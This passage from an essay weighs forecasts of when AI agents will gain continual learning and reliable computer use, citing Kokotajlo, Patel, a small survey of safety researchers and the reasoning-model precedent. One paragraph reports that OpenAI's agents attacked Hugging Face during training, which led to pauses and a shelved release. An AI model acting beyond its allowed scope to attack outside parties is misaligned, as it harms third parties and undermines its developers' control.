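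Kokotajlo's date depends on both an early coder and a large speed-up. Suppose Patel is right that continual learning needs seven years of research at the pace of 2025. If research continues at that pace until the coder arrives in February 2028, about 4.3 years of it will remain. If research then becomes ten times as fast, the rest will take five months and finish in July 2028. If it becomes three times as fast, it will finish in mid-2029, and if twice as fast, in spring 2030.

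His date for the coder has moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for a similar milestone, an "automated coder", moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the median had stayed at late 2029, his argument could not have supported an even chance of continual learning by the end of 2028.

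Patel finds this order of events implausible. Researchers have looked for a general learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that an automated researcher could find one while it lacked a child's ability to learn. Greenblatt, like Kokotajlo, expects AI research to be fully automated before AI can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. But his median for dramatic change was about 2032, so accepting this order doesn't determine the date.

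Testing time and chip supply also limit how much automated research can speed up progress. A faster researcher can write a new training method in an afternoon, but Patel's test is whether an AI video editor understands his preferences after six months. Simulations can shorten some of that testing, but they can't fully replace months of work with actual customers. Experiments also need chips, and writing code faster doesn't produce more of them.

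### A small survey of safety researchers

Ten AI safety researchers responded to a 2026 survey for a series of essays on the safety of continual learning, and one asked that their answers not be reported. The respondents included staff from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as well as doctoral students and an undergraduate.

Seven respondents answered the question about timing. Five of them gave less than a 50% chance that continual learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30%. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

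Respondents also read the survey's definition of continual learning differently. Two thought it seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skill files for itself. One thought it wasn't rigorous enough to forecast. Another gave a 40% chance of widespread agents, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes kept out of general use by cost, reliability or security problems.

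The organisers called the survey "fairly low-effort". The seven respondents were not a random sample of safety researchers, and they had been reading drafts of essays on the subject. Even if a random sample had given the same answers, the true share of safety researchers who would answer below 50% could have been anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The survey is best used as evidence that people who think about continual learning professionally disagree.

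Four of six respondents thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner, where "transformative" meant able to do the work of most full-time jobs or work that earns more than half of all wages. This bears on Kokotajlo's argument because, if automating AI research also turns out to require continual learning, automated research can't be what produces it.

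### Reasoning models as a precedent

Reasoning models show that a new ability can arrive sooner than the existing trend suggests. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In autumn 2024, when some commentators were saying that progress had stalled, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1. The new model answered about 70% of the questions correctly, roughly matching people with doctorates in the relevant subjects.

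Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers was a simple idea, but it hardly worked before 2023, because a long chain of reasoning almost always contained a mistake and gave the model no success to learn from. Once models made few enough mistakes, it quickly began to produce gains. Continual learning could follow a similar course if it depends on some ability crossing a threshold, such as how reliably a model can judge its own work.

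The effect on longer tasks was more gradual. The length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling every seven months, and possibly doubled every four months in 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 3.3 and the second by 8. The trend became steeper, but no single model jumped far above it, so a user would have noticed a break only after a year or so.

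Reasoning models also spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results by January 2025, and its reinforcement learning stage probably cost only about $1 million. This supports Patel's expectation that rivals would soon copy the first company to make progress on continual learning.

But the precedent is weakest for the tasks where continual learning is hardest, because their results can't be checked quickly. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, while the bakery's owner may not find out for a year that her tax return was wrong. One success is also little evidence of how often such breakthroughs happen, because people remember o1 and forget the ideas from the same period that led nowhere.

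### Why better evidence has not narrowed the range

New data has partly changed what people are forecasting, rather than bringing their forecasts together as it usually would. Patel wrote in December 2025 that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that work involves more than he had realised. He expects the same to happen again, with AI companies making significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and then another obstacle becoming visible. He says models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but their usefulness is growing only at the pace sceptics predict.

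That is a reasonable response to evidence, but it makes his long-range forecasts hard to disprove. His two dated bets from June 2025 are more useful because they describe specific jobs.

AI agents reached human level on OSWorld while still failing most longer workflows, so a forecaster who had equated OSWorld with office work would now have to count computer use as solved. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because cheap, automatically scored tasks are also good training material. It doesn't know whether performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a fixed amount or is falling further behind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. The best attempts to measure it include a simulated vending machine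 business and a real café and shop run by AI managers.

For continual learning, forecasters are mostly guessing when a discovery will happen. Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" major papers from a solution, according to Transformer. That would take six to ten years at one such paper every two years, consistent with his forecast of a decade, or three to five years at one a year. Researchers can extrapolate the gains from larger pre-training runs over many orders of magnitude, but Patel points out that no comparable public trend exists for reinforcement learning. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a gain the size of one GPT generation might take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

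People inside AI companies may know more than they can publish. Transformer reports that some readers took Douglas's prediction as a sign that Anthropic had made progress in private. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the company used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June, so what outsiders know can be at least four months out of date. One respondent to the safety survey thought companies might be closer than they appear, because their internal agents already share code and skill files.

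Insiders have been wrong before, and they have reasons to be optimistic in public. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected fully autonomous AI to enter the workforce in 2025, and that Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of all software code by the end of that year. Neither had happened by mid-January 2026. Outsiders' forecasts have also shifted. Wiblin (2026) describes how the expected arrival of transformative AI moved much earlier after the first reasoning models, then, in the second half of 2025, moved later than it had been before them.

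Safety decisions also made arrival dates more uncertain in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning that summer, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

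A two-week pause makes no difference to a forecast for 2028 or 2032, but a long or repeated one could. It would probably affect computer use first, because developers train agents by letting them act with tools. It would also slow the internal research that Kokotajlo's argument depends on. Withheld releases make forecasts harder to grade, because a company could have an ability on the forecast date that no customer can use. Patel's bet on his own taxes would then fail, while a forecast about what AI can do might be correct. None of the 2025 forecasts in the table specifies whether it means that an ability exists or that customers can use it.

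### The chance of getting both

Much of the discussion about AI employees assumes an assistant capable of both continual learning and computer use. If each ability has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the chance of having both by then is 25% if their arrivals are independent and 50% if they always arrive together.

| How the two are related | Both | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
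| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Partly linked | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Always together | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The middle row assumes a shared cause of the kind Kokotajlo describes, with a 50% chance that automated research takes off by 2028. If it does, each ability has a 90% chance of arriving, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. The shared cause raises the chance that both arrive and the chance that neither does.

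Patel's dates imply a lower figure. He gave even odds for the tax job by 2028 but for human-like learning only by 2032, so his chance of human-like learning by 2028 must be below 50%. If that chance were 15%, the chance of both by 2028 would be at most 15%, however closely the two were linked. On his view, the bakery's owner will probably spend some years with an assistant that can file her tax return but has to be told about the van again.
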